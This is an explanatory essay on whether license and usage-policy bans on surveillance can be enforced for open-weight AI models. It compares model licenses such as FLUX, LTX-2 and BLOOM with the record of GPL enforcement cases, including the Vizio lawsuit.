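# Do Usage Restrictions on Open AI Model Weights Constrain Misuse? The Enforcement Record and the Test of Audio-Visual Surveillance

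## What a usage restriction on open weights is and what enforcing it requires

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model does its task well, and the weights then determine how the model responds to input. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it. Many developers attach terms to the download that forbid certain uses, and some of these terms forbid surveillance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open-weight AI, argues that the enforceability of these restrictions is often limited and that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms. How far that is true depends on who can detect a violation and who can act on it.

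### Publishing a model and hosting one

A developer can instead keep the weights private and sell access to the model, which runs on the developer's own servers. Users reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log it, screen it, refuse it or close the sender's account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells customers in its *Usage policies* (2026) that it monitors use and that people who break its rules may lose access.

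Several arrangements fall between these two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of release options that starts with closed models and API access, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. It continues through downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, to releases that also include the training data and code. Some releases in that last group, including BLOOM from the BigScience research project, still carry license limits on use, while others carry none. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, adds the managed provider, which runs someone else's open model on its own infrastructure for paying customers. Such a provider can monitor its customers much as OpenAI can, but the model's developer still cannot monitor them.

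Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that "once model weights are published, developers lose control." A download puts a complete copy of the weights on the user's computer, where the user can run it in software of their choice, without an internet connection or any contact with the developer. Footage, recordings and results stay on the machine, which Cooley describes as the main attraction for companies with sensitive data. This also shifts the job of monitoring use from the provider to whoever runs the model. The user can leave out any filter the developer shipped with the weights, and copies already downloaded keep working even if the developer takes down the download page.

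Some developers try to regain that control through their licenses. The Israeli company Lightricks publishes LTX-2, a family of models that generate video and sound, among other things. In its *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026), it reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it has no connection to a user's machine when the model runs offline. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image and video models, relies on its paying customers to cooperate. Under its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), a business that runs a FLUX model on its own servers must report figures such as the number of images it generates, or install tracking software if Black Forest Labs requires it, and must delete the model when the license ends. An image count is enough for billing, but it doesn't show who appears in the images or why the customer made them.

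### Three places to put a ban

Black Forest Labs restricts the use of its models in all three of the usual ways. One is a clause in the license that comes with the weights. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* forbids use for "purposes of surveillance, including any research or development relating to surveillance". Lawyers call this a behavioral-use clause because it restricts what people do with the model, whoever they are. It covers lawful as well as unlawful surveillance, and it applies to data the model produces as well as to the model itself, so someone who generated faces to train a recognition system would also break it. Other developers do not name surveillance in their restrictions. Lightricks omits it from the twenty forbidden uses it lists for LTX-2, although the bans on unlawful use and on certain law-enforcement predictions would cover some of it.

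A developer can also list the forbidden uses in a separate acceptable-use policy that the license refers to, as Meta does with its *Llama 3.2 Community License*. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits use "for any military, surveillance or law enforcement purpose".

A usage policy published separately from a model's license is weak if the license does not refer to it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of them carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that grants broad rights with no limit on purpose, while Alibaba's usage policy is on a website that neither the license nor the model's documentation mentions. Users may never have seen that policy or agreed to it, and Chae and colleagues expect the permissive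 license to override it. The FLUX family has a similar problem. Black Forest Labs publishes the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of its FLUX.2 klein model under Apache 2.0, but its usage policy is addressed to anyone who uses any FLUX model. People who download the small model therefore receive a license that does not ban surveillance, although the policy on the company's website does.

The remaining form is a service contract for a hosted model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026) give customers access to the models only through "an API that we control" and make the usage policy part of the contract. The forbidden uses are the same, but here the company can, without anyone's permission, suspend or block a customer who tries to get around its limits on use.

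### Conditions and covenants

Lawyers distinguish between a condition and a covenant. Suppose a landowner lets a neighbor cross a field. If the permission lasts only as long as the neighbor keeps the gate shut, keeping it shut is a condition, and a neighbor who leaves it open loses permission and is trespassing. If the neighbor has a right to cross and separately promises to shut the gate, the promise is a covenant. Leaving the gate open breaks that promise, and the neighbor owes the landowner for any sheep that get out, but crossing the field is still lawful.

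Breaking a condition of a license ends the permission to copy and use the work, and further copying can be copyright infringement. Breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, while copyright applies to everyone, including someone who got the file from a friend. Contract damages also normally compensate the party who sues for its own loss. When a store uses a model to follow shoppers, the shoppers are harmed and the developer loses almost nothing.

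The FLUX license leans toward conditions, because Black Forest Labs grants its rights "subject to your compliance" and the license ends automatically on any breach. The Lightricks license combines conditions with promises. It grants rights subject to its list of restrictions, but it also has the user "agree not to use" the model in the listed ways, and Lightricks must send written notice to end the license. This wording does not settle the matter, because a court would first have to decide whether weights qualify for copyright.

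### The surveillance at issue

Audio-visual AI means models that process or generate sound, images or video. Some turn speech into text, recognize a voice or face, follow a person from camera to camera, or read lips. Surveillance use means monitoring, identifying or recording people without their agreement, whether by a police force, an employer or a partner with a hidden microphone.

Developers' lists of forbidden uses largely reflect what worries them. OpenAI forbids customers to build face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, to use bodily features to identify people remotely and in real time in public spaces, and to infer emotions at work or in school except for medical or safety reasons. Black Forest Labs has a similar list for users in the European Union, drawn from the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. Covert transcription of private conversations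 belongs among these uses too, though neither company names it.

OpenAI also allows law-enforcement and intelligence work after its own review and approval, and it can turn down a particular agency. A police force that has already downloaded a model faces no such review before using it.

The FLUX clause is the clearest surveillance ban among these licenses, but it covers models that mostly generate and edit images. An operator who wants to identify people in a crowd by their faces needs a recognition model, which may come from another developer under different terms.

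### What enforcement takes

To enforce a usage restriction, someone has to notice the violation and identify the violator. Enforcement also requires a valid legal claim, a court or agency that can reach the violator, and a penalty that outweighs the gain. If any of these five conditions isn't met, a determined violator has little to fear.

Noticing violations is the weakest part of enforcement for open weights. Developers of open models, write Chae and colleagues, "often lack practical mechanisms to monitor, detect, or remediate" what users do. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, looked at how open-source projects catch license violations through automatic code scanners, manual reviews and community reports. A scanner can show that a product contains the licensed code, but it is much less likely to show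 what the product does with it, which is what a behavioral-use clause restricts. They see some promise in fingerprints that identify a model and in watermarks hidden in its output. These help most when the output circulates, because an investigator can then examine it. A fake video has to reach an audience to have its effect, whereas a face match appears on one operator's screen. Black Forest Labs says that it may approach "known deployers" of one of its open image-editing models at random to check that they use filters or manual review, but these checks would miss operators who hide.

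A company can easily identify a violator who has an account and a payment card on file. Someone who downloads the weights may have clicked through a consent page, but the FLUX license also lets people pass copies on if they include the license, so the person who breaks the usage restriction may never have dealt with the company.

Enforcing a usage restriction requires someone who has the right to sue and is willing to do so. Black Forest Labs states that its license gives no rights to third parties, so a person surveilled with a FLUX model cannot sue under it. Only the company can, and it would have to pay for a lawsuit over harm to other people. When Henderson and Lemley wrote *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), AI companies had made no effort to enforce their usage restrictions.

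A licensor's ability to reach a violator depends on the violator's location and power. Lightricks sends disputes to arbitration in New York. An award from New York matters to a company with an office or bank account there or in a country that honors such awards, but it matters little to a foreign security service, which can usually also plead state immunity.

Finally, penalties tend to be based on the developer's lost income. Lightricks sets a penalty in advance for companies with annual revenue of at least $10 million that use LTX-2 commercially outside its terms. They owe the license fee they would have paid, plus double that fee. For surveillance, that sum could be trivial, because it doesn't depend on how much the company gained or how much it harmed the people it watched. A developer can also end the license and demand that the user delete the model, but a user who has already ignored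 the ban can refuse.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists who study law enforcement treat a penalty as a cost that a violator may or may not have to pay, and discount it by the odds:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of enforcement once detected × penalty

A violator who cares only about money will break a usage restriction whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. In a hypothetical case, a company would make $1 million by using an open model for forbidden surveillance. The developer has a 2% chance of discovering the violation, a discovered violation has a 10% chance of leading to a successful claim, and the penalty is $5 million. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.10 × $5 million = $10,000, or 1% of the gain.

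Because the terms multiply, a large improvement in one of them may not be enough. With the other figures unchanged, the penalty would have to rise to $500 million before the company broke even. If the developer instead caught every violation, the expected penalty would still be only $500,000. A 10% chance that a discovered violation ends in a penalty is not especially pessimistic, because the developer has to identify the violator, prove a valid claim and find a court that can reach the violator. If each of those steps had an independent 50% chance of success, one discovered violation in eight would end in a penalty.

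Usage restrictions are easier to enforce on a hosted model than on open weights. The provider sees the requests, so it is more likely to detect violations, and it can close a violator's account without going to court. Closing the account also denies the violator any gain from further use.

The formula leaves out several reasons why a company might obey a restriction that nobody is likely to enforce. Customers may ask about licenses before they sign. A news story about spying on employees can cost more than a court judgment. Lawyers also often act well before a lawsuit is likely. The first item on Cooley's checklist for companies that want to deploy an open-weight model is to confirm that the license permits the intended use. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, calls the unfamiliar and restrictive drafting of these licenses a legal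 risk that real open-source licenses do not carry. A cautious legal department may respond by choosing another model, in which case the restriction has changed the company's behavior without being enforced.

These pressures work on organizations with reputations to protect and lawyers to consult, but they have little effect on a stalker or an agency that works in secret. Chae and colleagues nonetheless put much of their hope in these pressures, and propose reputation scores for developers, reporting channels for users, and removing repeatedly misused models from download sites. They say it is still an open question whether such measures would reduce misuse, and they expect cause and effect to be hard to establish.

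## Copyleft lawsuits from the first GPL cases to Vizio

The longest record of enforcing license terms on files that anyone can copy comes from free software. Programmers have published code under the GNU General Public License (GPL) since 1989. Since 2004 they have sued violators, often companies far larger than themselves, and have usually won or settled. But the GPL only sets rules for passing software on, and leaves everyone free to run it for any purpose, including surveillance.

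### What the GPL requires

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. A compiler turns it into an executable, which a computer can run but is very hard for people to change. The buyer of a television or router normally gets only the executable. Under a copyleft license, anyone may copy, change and distribute the program, but whoever distributes it must also pass on the source code and the same permissions.

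GPLv2, the second version of the license, dates from 1991 and still covers Linux, the operating system in many televisions and routers. A company that ships a product containing GPLv2 software must include the complete source code or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone who asks. The source code must include the scripts that control compilation and installation, because the other files may be useless without them. A related license, the LGPL, covers libraries, which are components that other programs use. It lets a company combine a library with its own secret code, provided that users can replace the library with a version they have modified.

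GPLv2 covers only copying, distribution and modification, and states that "the act of running the Program is not restricted." A police force may therefore run Linux on the server that holds its face-recognition database. An employer may adapt a GPL program to monitor its staff and keep the code private, as long as it doesn't distribute the result. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the license, intended this and includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose in its definition of free software. Distributors may not add their own restrictions, so a developer who builds on someone else's GPL code cannot ban its use for surveillance.

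### Suits by the people who wrote the code

A distributor who breaks GPLv2 loses the license automatically, and further distribution is then copyright infringement. Harald Welte, a German programmer who had written part of the firewall code in Linux, found that code in wireless routers from Sitecom, a Dutch maker of network equipment. Sitecom supplied neither the source code nor the text of the license. In 2004 a Munich court upheld Welte's preliminary injunction against Sitecom's German subsidiary. The judges reasoned that attacking the GPL could not help Sitecom, because without the GPL it had no permission to distribute Welte's code at all. Two years later a Frankfurt court ordered D-Link, another equipment maker, to reimburse Welte for his legal costs, the device he had bought as a test and the work of examining its software.

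The American cases began with BusyBox, a set of small utilities packed into one program for devices with little memory. In September 2007 two of its developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley, sued Monsoon Multimedia, a maker of video equipment. Monsoon settled within weeks, agreeing to publish its source code, appoint an open-source compliance officer and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against other companies, including Verizon, ended in similar settlements.

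In December 2009 Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York nonprofit that supports free software projects, sued fourteen companies, including Best Buy, Samsung and Westinghouse Digital. Westinghouse stopped defending itself, and the following year a federal judge in New York ordered it to stop distributing BusyBox, pay $90,000 in damages and about $48,000 in legal costs, and hand over its remaining infringing televisions. The judgment settled little law, because nobody had argued the other side. Andersen did not have to prove that he had lost any money, because US copyright law sets a range of damages per work.

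*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the most important American ruling on license terms in general. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that published model railroad software under the Artistic License, an open-source license less strict than the GPL. Matthew Katzer's company used files from the project in a commercial product without the notices that the license required, including a description of its changes. The trial judge treated these terms as mere promises. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that they were conditions, because the license granted its permissions "provided that" users met them, which is the ordinary wording for a condition under California law. Breaking them could therefore be copyright infringement. After the case returned to the trial court, the judge still refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not shown enough harm. Katzer settled in 2010 for $100,000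 and a permanent injunction.

Two later plaintiffs could estimate their damages in money because they also sold the software they gave away under the GPL. Artifex sells commercial licenses for Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, to companies that want to keep their own code secret. Hancom, a South Korean maker of office software, built Ghostscript into its products without buying a license or publishing its source code. In 2017 a federal judge in California let Artifex's copyright and contract claims go forward, and later accepted that a jury could use the price of a commercial license to measure the damages. The companies settled in December 2017.

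The French firm Entr'Ouvert had a similar business with Lasso, a library for logging in to several services with one account. The telecom company Orange used Lasso in a system for the French government's public-services website, and Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. Two courts ruled that a licensee's breach gave the firm only a contract claim, but France's highest court overturned that in 2022. In 2024, thirteen years after the suit began, the Paris Court of Appeal found infringement and awarded well over half a million euros.

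A developer that bans surveillance outright could not easily use this method because, unlike Artifex, it has no list price for the permission it refuses to sell.

### Enforcement as a business

Copyright in a large open-source project is spread among its contributors, any of whom may be able to sue. Linux had an estimated 20,000 or more contributors by 2020, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*. Patrick McHardy, who had once led the team behind the Linux firewall code, used his copyright to make money. From about 2013 he approached dozens of companies in Germany over GPL violations, many of them minor. He would ask a company to sign an undertaking, common in German practice, to pay a fixed penalty for any further breach, then return with another violation and collect the penalty.

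The netfilter project's core team suspended Patrick McHardy in 2016. Two years later he withdrew a case from an appeals court in Cologne after the judges voiced doubts about it, and in 2022 he accepted a settlement under which enforcing the team's copyrights requires approval from a majority of its active members. Meanwhile, the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published principles that put compliance ahead of money, and many Linux developers pledged to give violators time to fix a first breach before losing their license.

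McHardy's campaign shows the risk of enforcing licenses for profit. Companies paid him to end a legal nuisance, and the payments did little for anyone who wanted the source code. An owner of model copyrights could similarly use a vaguely worded ban on surveillance to pursue companies with money over technical breaches, while ignoring the operators who do the most harm.

### A customer's suit against Vizio

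The Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio, an American television brand that Walmart bought in 2024, as a customer and did not ask for money. Members of the public first complained to the Conservancy in 2012 that Vizio sets contained GPL software without source code, and a couple more complaints followed over the next six years, according to *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, an early 2026 talk by Denver Gingerich, the nonprofit's director of compliance. In 2018 the staff bought a Vizio television, found Linux on it, and wrote to the company.

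Vizio sent the Conservancy its first package of source code in January 2019. The package lacked files needed to compile it, so the Conservancy's staff wrote a detailed report and Vizio tried again. By the end of the year Vizio had sent six packages and the Conservancy had written six reports, but none of the packages would fully compile, according to PPC Land's account of the complaint. Vizio's last message came in January 2020, and the Conservancy followed up six times over the next five months without a reply. In July 2021 it bought three newer models, which also came without source code, and in October it sued. It argues that it has a right to the code because it owns several Vizio televisions and their operating system builds on Linux, according to *Yearslong fight over users' right to tweak smart TV software*, a news article from May 2026.

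Gingerich's account of what is still missing shows how concrete the evidence in a GPL case can be. The television has eight Linux kernel modules in executable form with no source code, although most of them carry a GPL label. Some source files in U-Boot, the GPL-licensed program that starts the device, begin with a notice calling them confidential and proprietary. Vizio's build scripts run for several hours and leave more than a million files, with no explanation of what to do with them. For comparison, Gingerich reads out Samsung's instructions for compiling the software for one of its televisions, copying it to a USB stick and installing it through a port on the set.

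An engineer can check all of this by compiling the code and seeing whether it works. That test can't show whether someone has broken a ban on surveillance, because the software does not show whom the cameras recorded or who agreed to the recording.

### Whether a buyer can enforce the license

The Conservancy did not write the code, so it sued for breach of contract. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021), a lawyer's commentary, explains that the complaint presents the GPL as an ordinary bargain in which the programmers give permission to use their code and the distributor promises in exchange to give its customers the source. The Conservancy claims to be a third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract whom the parties meant to benefit and who may therefore enforce it. Its *Current Status of Vizio Case* stresses that it is asking for "specific performance", an order to do what the contract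 requires. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) writes that the order might extend to proprietary parts of the television's software, depending on how Vizio combined the code.

Vizio first argued preemption, meaning that only copyright law could govern such a claim. A federal judge rejected this in 2022, and a state judge, Sandy Leal, rejected it again in 2023, because copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code. Preemption is a harder problem for a ban on use, as a later section discusses. The 2022 ruling also described the duty to supply source code as a covenant, according to PPC Land, even though GPLv2 introduces that duty with "provided that", a phrase the appeals court in *Jacobsen* had read as marking a condition. If courts still differ over the central obligation of a license as well known as the GPL, a model developer can't be sure how they would classify a new clause about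 surveillance.

Vizio also argued that buyers have no standing to enforce the GPL. California law allows a third party to sue on a contract if the third party would benefit from it, a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and allowing the suit fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the last condition. It pointed to a Free Software Foundation web page saying that copyright holders have the power to enforce the GPL, and to a similar statement by Bradley Kühn of the Conservancy itself. It also warned that tens of thousands of lawsuits could follow.

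Leal's ruling for the Orange County Superior Court in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2023) left the question for trial but leaned toward the buyer. She excluded the web page as hearsay and noted that the license offers source code to "any third party". She also relied on a well-known inheritance case. Mrs. Beman wanted her niece Marion to have some money, and her husband promised to leave it to Marion in his will but didn't. Only Mrs. Beman's estate had been a party to the deal, but it had no reason to sue, since it would pay the lawyers and Marion would get the money. Courts therefore let Marion sue. Leal reasoned that programmers who give away their code are in much the same position as the estate, because they would bear the cost of enforcing the GPL with no real benefit to themselves.

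The argument applies even better to surveillance, where the people on camera would be the natural plaintiffs. But Leal also relied on the wording of the GPL, which contains a promise to third parties and no language that excludes them. The FLUX license does exclude them, so a win for the Conservancy would not help someone surveilled with a FLUX model. A developer could instead name the people an operator records as intended beneficiaries of the ban. Those people would then have a claim in principle, but they would still have to find out which model the operator was running.

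### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Before trial the Conservancy added a simpler argument. The menus of Vizio's televisions offer source code on request. A Conservancy employee had requested it through customer support, and the nonprofit argued that this request accepted the offer and created a direct contract with Vizio. Vizio (2025) objected in a court filing that the Conservancy was trying to change its whole theory of the case as trial approached. On December 4, 2025, Leal issued a tentative ruling in favor of the direct contract. She also tentatively rejected the third-party-beneficiary argument, mainly on procedural grounds, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). California judges use tentative rulings to show lawyers which way they are leaning before a hearing, and may change their minds.

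On December 23, Leal ruled for Vizio on a separate question. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), she held for the Orange County Superior Court that GPLv2 does not require a company to let owners reinstall modified software on a television while ensuring that the television still works. Vizio must supply the code so that people can revise it and use it in other applications. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, welcomed the ruling. He has long held that GPLv2 is about access to source code and gives no control over hardware. He added that Vizio's original failure to provide the code was "obviously not ok".

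In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the Software Freedom Conservancy replied that it had never asked for a guarantee that a modified television would keep working. It says that it wants the installation scripts and does not mind if Vizio's own apps stop running. But in earlier written answers in the case, it had said that Vizio should supply files that a person of ordinary skill could install on the same device with "all features of the original program" intact, which weakens its reply. Leal read those answers as putting the issue before the court.

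The third ruling, on February 17, 2026, sent both contract theories to trial. According to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, Leal found the buyer's right to enforce the license unsettled because it depended partly on disputed evidence about what the license was meant to do. The direct contract also raised questions for a jury, since the two sides disagreed about who had asked for the code and when. Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to have trouble showing that the breach harmed it, though an order to produce the code would not require putting a figure on that harm.

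The Software Freedom Conservancy once expected the Vizio trial in 2024. Kühn (2026) explains in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* that a later date, January 12, 2026, fell through because an older case needed the courtroom. In June 2026 the Conservancy listed the trial for August 10–19, dates that Washington (2026) also reported in *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*. Those dates seem to have slipped as well. In early December 2026 the Conservancy's page still described the case as ongoing, gave the trial date only as "late 2026" and reported no verdict. The page's last dated update is from February, so it may be out of date.

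Even a complete victory for the Conservancy would cost Vizio little compared with what its software earns, so the lawsuit is a weak financial deterrent. In 2022, Vizio reported almost $300 million in gross profit from advertising and data sales, against $15 million from selling hardware. The Conservancy is not seeking damages, so at worst Vizio would have to pay its lawyers and comply with the license several years late.

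Vizio's advertising business also connects the case to surveillance. Its televisions use automatic content recognition to identify what is on the screen, so that the company can sell information about what people watch. In 2017 Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and the state of New Jersey that it had collected such data from more than 11 million sets without consent. The regulators could act because consumer law covers what a company does with its customers' data. The GPL does not cover this, so tracking viewers on sets that ran Linux did not breach the license.

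Copyleft can still help viewers indirectly. The Conservancy says that it bought the first television to develop an operating system that would not track people, and a skilled owner with the source code could look for the tracking software and remove it. The owner would then need to install the changed software on the set, which the December 23 ruling made doubtful. Copyleft helps people protect themselves only from devices they own, so it does not help a shopper whom someone else's camera is following.

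### Compliance outside the courtroom

Most open-source disputes never reach a judge. The law firm Proskauer noted in 2021, when the Vizio suit was new, that advocacy groups usually work out a solution with the violator. Welte's project, gpl-violations.org, reported in 2006 that it had closed its hundredth case, of which only a handful had gone to court. Some out-of-court settlements have had large effects. In 2003, after programmers complained, the router maker Linksys released the source code for one of its wireless routers. Volunteers used it to build OpenWrt, a replacement operating system that now runs on many brands of router. The Conservancy cites OpenWrt as the sort of project it hopes for in televisions.

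The number of violators who escape enforcement is much harder to establish. Kühn, who has enforced the GPL for more than two decades, wrote in 2009 that he was finding about one new violating company a day. Groups like the Conservancy can pursue only a small part of these. Its BusyBox and Vizio suits are twelve years apart, and nine years passed between the first complaint about Vizio and the lawsuit. Nobody has a reliable count of all violations, so any figure for the share that enforcers pursue would be a guess. The known cases also lean toward consumer electronics, where curious buyers examine the products.

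Companies have nonetheless spent a good deal on compliance. Many keep inventories of the open-source code in their products, and an international standard for compliance programs, ISO/IEC 5230, has existed since 2020. After the Vizio rulings, Baker Botts advised manufacturers to set up repeatable procedures for answering requests for source code, and DLA Piper (2026) urged companies to learn what their licenses require before they have to disclose their own code. These measures show effort but are weaker evidence of results. Samsung, whose instructions Gingerich holds up as a model, was one of the defendants in 2009, which is consistent with the idea that lawsuits improve behavior, but they did not have the same effect on Vizio, which sold televisions in the same market.

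A manufacturer has reason to care about license terms even when a lawsuit is unlikely, because a court that finds infringement can order it to stop shipping a product. A single component worth nothing on its own can hold up a whole line of televisions. The operator of a secret surveillance system doesn't face this risk because it has no products to ship.

### What a hidden use of model weights lacks

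Every enforcer in these cases started with a physical device. Welte bought a router, and the Conservancy bought televisions at ordinary stores. They could then extract the software and compare it with the published code without the manufacturer's help. If a supermarket chain downloads a person-tracking model whose license bans surveillance and runs it on a server in a back office, an enforcer has no device to buy and inspect. Shoppers see the same kind of camera that stores have had for decades, and they cannot tell whether a model is analyzing the footage, let alone which one.

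The GPL does little in that back office, because a company that doesn't distribute its modified software has no duty to publish the source code. The stricter Affero GPL requires anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the source code. But this duty is owed only to people who interact with the software, and the shopper in front of the camera doesn't use the tracking model in any ordinary sense.

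The comparison with copyleft holds up better for products. A researcher who buys a doorbell or security camera containing an open model's weights may be able to extract and identify them. The seller can be identified too, and its retailers have reason to avoid being sued along with it, as Best Buy was. A developer that wanted its surveillance ban to have some effect would do best to start with such products, though Vizio's case suggests that enforcement could still take a long time. Finding the model in a camera would also prove only that the seller distributed it, which the license may allow, and not how buyers use their cameras.

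No defendant could seriously deny that copyright covers source code, so the GPL's enforcers could always threaten an infringement claim. Proving who owns which parts of the code can still be difficult. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware with financial support from the Software Freedom Conservancy. He lost in Hamburg in 2016 and again on appeal in 2019 because he had not adequately shown which of his own work VMware had used. Model weights raise a more basic doubt, because they may not have an author in the legal sense at all.

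The Conservancy has also spent years on a case that will not pay for itself. By early 2026 the Vizio docket held 710 entries, and Gingerich alone had answered questions from the company's lawyers under oath for ten hours. Donations fund the work, and the nonprofit has used some of them to hire an in-house litigator. Programmers donate because they expect to use the code that enforcement frees. No group with a comparable record has taken up bans on harmful uses of AI models, and winning a surveillance case would not give its supporters any code to use.

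Late compliance also does more good in a copyleft case than in a surveillance case. A manufacturer that withheld source code for years can still publish it, and people who own the product can then use it. If an operator has already used a model to identify the people at a demonstration, a judge can order the model deleted, but whoever received the list of names will still have it.

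## Behavioral-use licenses: what they forbid and how widely they are used

Long before AI developers did, a few programmers departed from the GPL's rule that software may be run for any purpose and tried to forbid uses they disliked. Few others adopted their clauses, but the clauses show most of the problems that later license writers faced.

### Purpose clauses in ordinary software

Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, published his JSON code in the early 2000s under the MIT License, a short permissive license, with one added sentence, "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) points out that most users can probably convince themselves that they are not doing evil. Those who took the sentence seriously were mostly lawyers. Crockford has often said that IBM asked for an exemption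 for another of his programs, and that he gave the company, its customers and its "minions" permission to use it for evil. In 2016, the Apache Software Foundation barred code under this license from the hundreds of open-source projects it hosts. The maintainers of the Java version dropped the clause in 2022 and put their code in the public domain.

Lerna, a tool for managing large JavaScript projects, avoided this vagueness by naming the organizations it barred, so anyone could check whether an employer was on the list. In August 2018 a contributor added a clause to its MIT license that denied permission to organizations including Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir because they worked with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Other developers protested, and the lead maintainer, who had accepted the change, reversed it within days. Even if the clause had stayed, the listed companies could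 have kept using earlier versions under the old license.

Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, wrote the Hippocratic License in 2019. It forbids uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Version 3.0, from 2021, lets a project add optional modules, one of which bars government agencies and multinational corporations that take part in mass surveillance. It also gives people harmed by a violation the right to sue, which the FLUX license rules out. Few sizable projects have adopted the Hippocratic License.

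None of these licenses counts as open source under the Open Source Definition, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains. The definition bars licenses from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavor. To explain why, Bruce Perens, who drafted it, cited a University of California license that barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. Perens called the ban laudable under apartheid, but it remained in force after apartheid ended, and everyone who adapted the program had to keep it in their own license.

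Use restrictions also create a practical problem, because a commercial product may contain hundreds of open-source components. If each author could forbid some purposes, the manufacturer would have to comply with every author's restrictions at once, including those of authors who disagreed with each other.

### How a RAIL works

Contractor and colleagues accepted that their proposal would depart from open source. They argued that AI developers had two poor options, releasing a model to everyone or keeping it private, and that a license could offer something in between while legislators caught up. They wrote sample clauses for existing models, using the published fact sheets that list each model's weaknesses.

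Two of their examples concern audio-visual AI. One model detects objects in images but does badly in poor light, so its sample clause forbids use "in the context of law enforcement, security, or surveillance". The other classifies sounds but does badly with noise and had not been tested on different types of voice. Its clause forbids using it to identify people for legal or security purposes if the intent is to affect their livelihood or liberty. In both cases, the model's errors give the developer a concrete reason for the ban, but that reason weakens as models become more accurate, and accurate surveillance may worry people more.

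The best-known RAILs date from 2022, when BigScience released the language model BLOOM and other developers released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both licenses grant broad rights to copy, change and share the model, then list about a dozen forbidden uses in an attachment. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), an OpenRAIL restricts behavior but otherwise allows unlimited use, modification and distribution, provided that the restrictions are passed on with the model. A RAIL without "Open" in its name may add other limits, such as allowing only research use.

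Suppose Ana downloads BLOOM, trains it further on legal documents and gives the result to Ben. Ana has agreed not to use the model in the forbidden ways. She must also include the same restrictions as enforceable terms in her agreement with Ben, and tell him about them. Ben owes the same duty to anyone who receives a copy from him. The license also treats a model as a derivative if someone trained it on BLOOM's output to make it perform similarly, so the restrictions should apply to that model too.

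The design borrows from copyleft licenses such as the GPL, but passes on restrictions instead of freedoms. It also depends on each distributor attaching the terms. If Ana forgets to attach them, Ben has agreed to nothing, and BigScience would have to rely on copyright in the weights, which a court may not recognize. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a comparison of thirty developers' policies, cites a further objection from the legal literature that Ana has to include the restrictions but doesn't have to enforce them, and that the original developer may be unable to sue Ben for breaking them.

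### What the licenses say about surveillance

The word "surveillance" does not appear in the list of forbidden uses in BLOOM's license, although people often describe RAILs as bans on surveillance. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), for example, gives surveillance as a use that such licenses prohibit and cites BLOOM's license. The closest items in BLOOM's list forbid generating personal information that can be used to harm someone, and generating information for law enforcement, the administration of justice, immigration or asylum processes, such as a prediction that a person will commit a crime.

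McDuff and colleagues compared seven licenses and sorted 77 clauses into 22 types. Only two types mention surveillance or remote identification. One forbids military surveillance, and the other forbids real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. Both appear in the ImpACT licenses written by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, but neither appears in the BLOOM license.

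Meta's Llama policy does not use the word either. It forbids espionage, and it forbids collecting or inferring private information about people, including their identity, unless the user has obtained the right to do so under applicable law. The second rule therefore does little to restrict monitoring that is legal in the user's country. In 2024, Google's general policy for its AI services instead forbade "tracking or monitoring people without their consent".

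These differences affect ordinary uses. Suppose a department store, in a place where this is legal, uses a model to follow shoppers from camera to camera and study what they buy. The FLUX license forbids this outright, and Google's wording would forbid it unless the shoppers agreed. Llama's policy probably allows it. So does BLOOM's license, as long as the store doesn't use the information to harm anyone. If the police used the footage to predict who would steal, they would break the BLOOM license but might still comply with Llama's.

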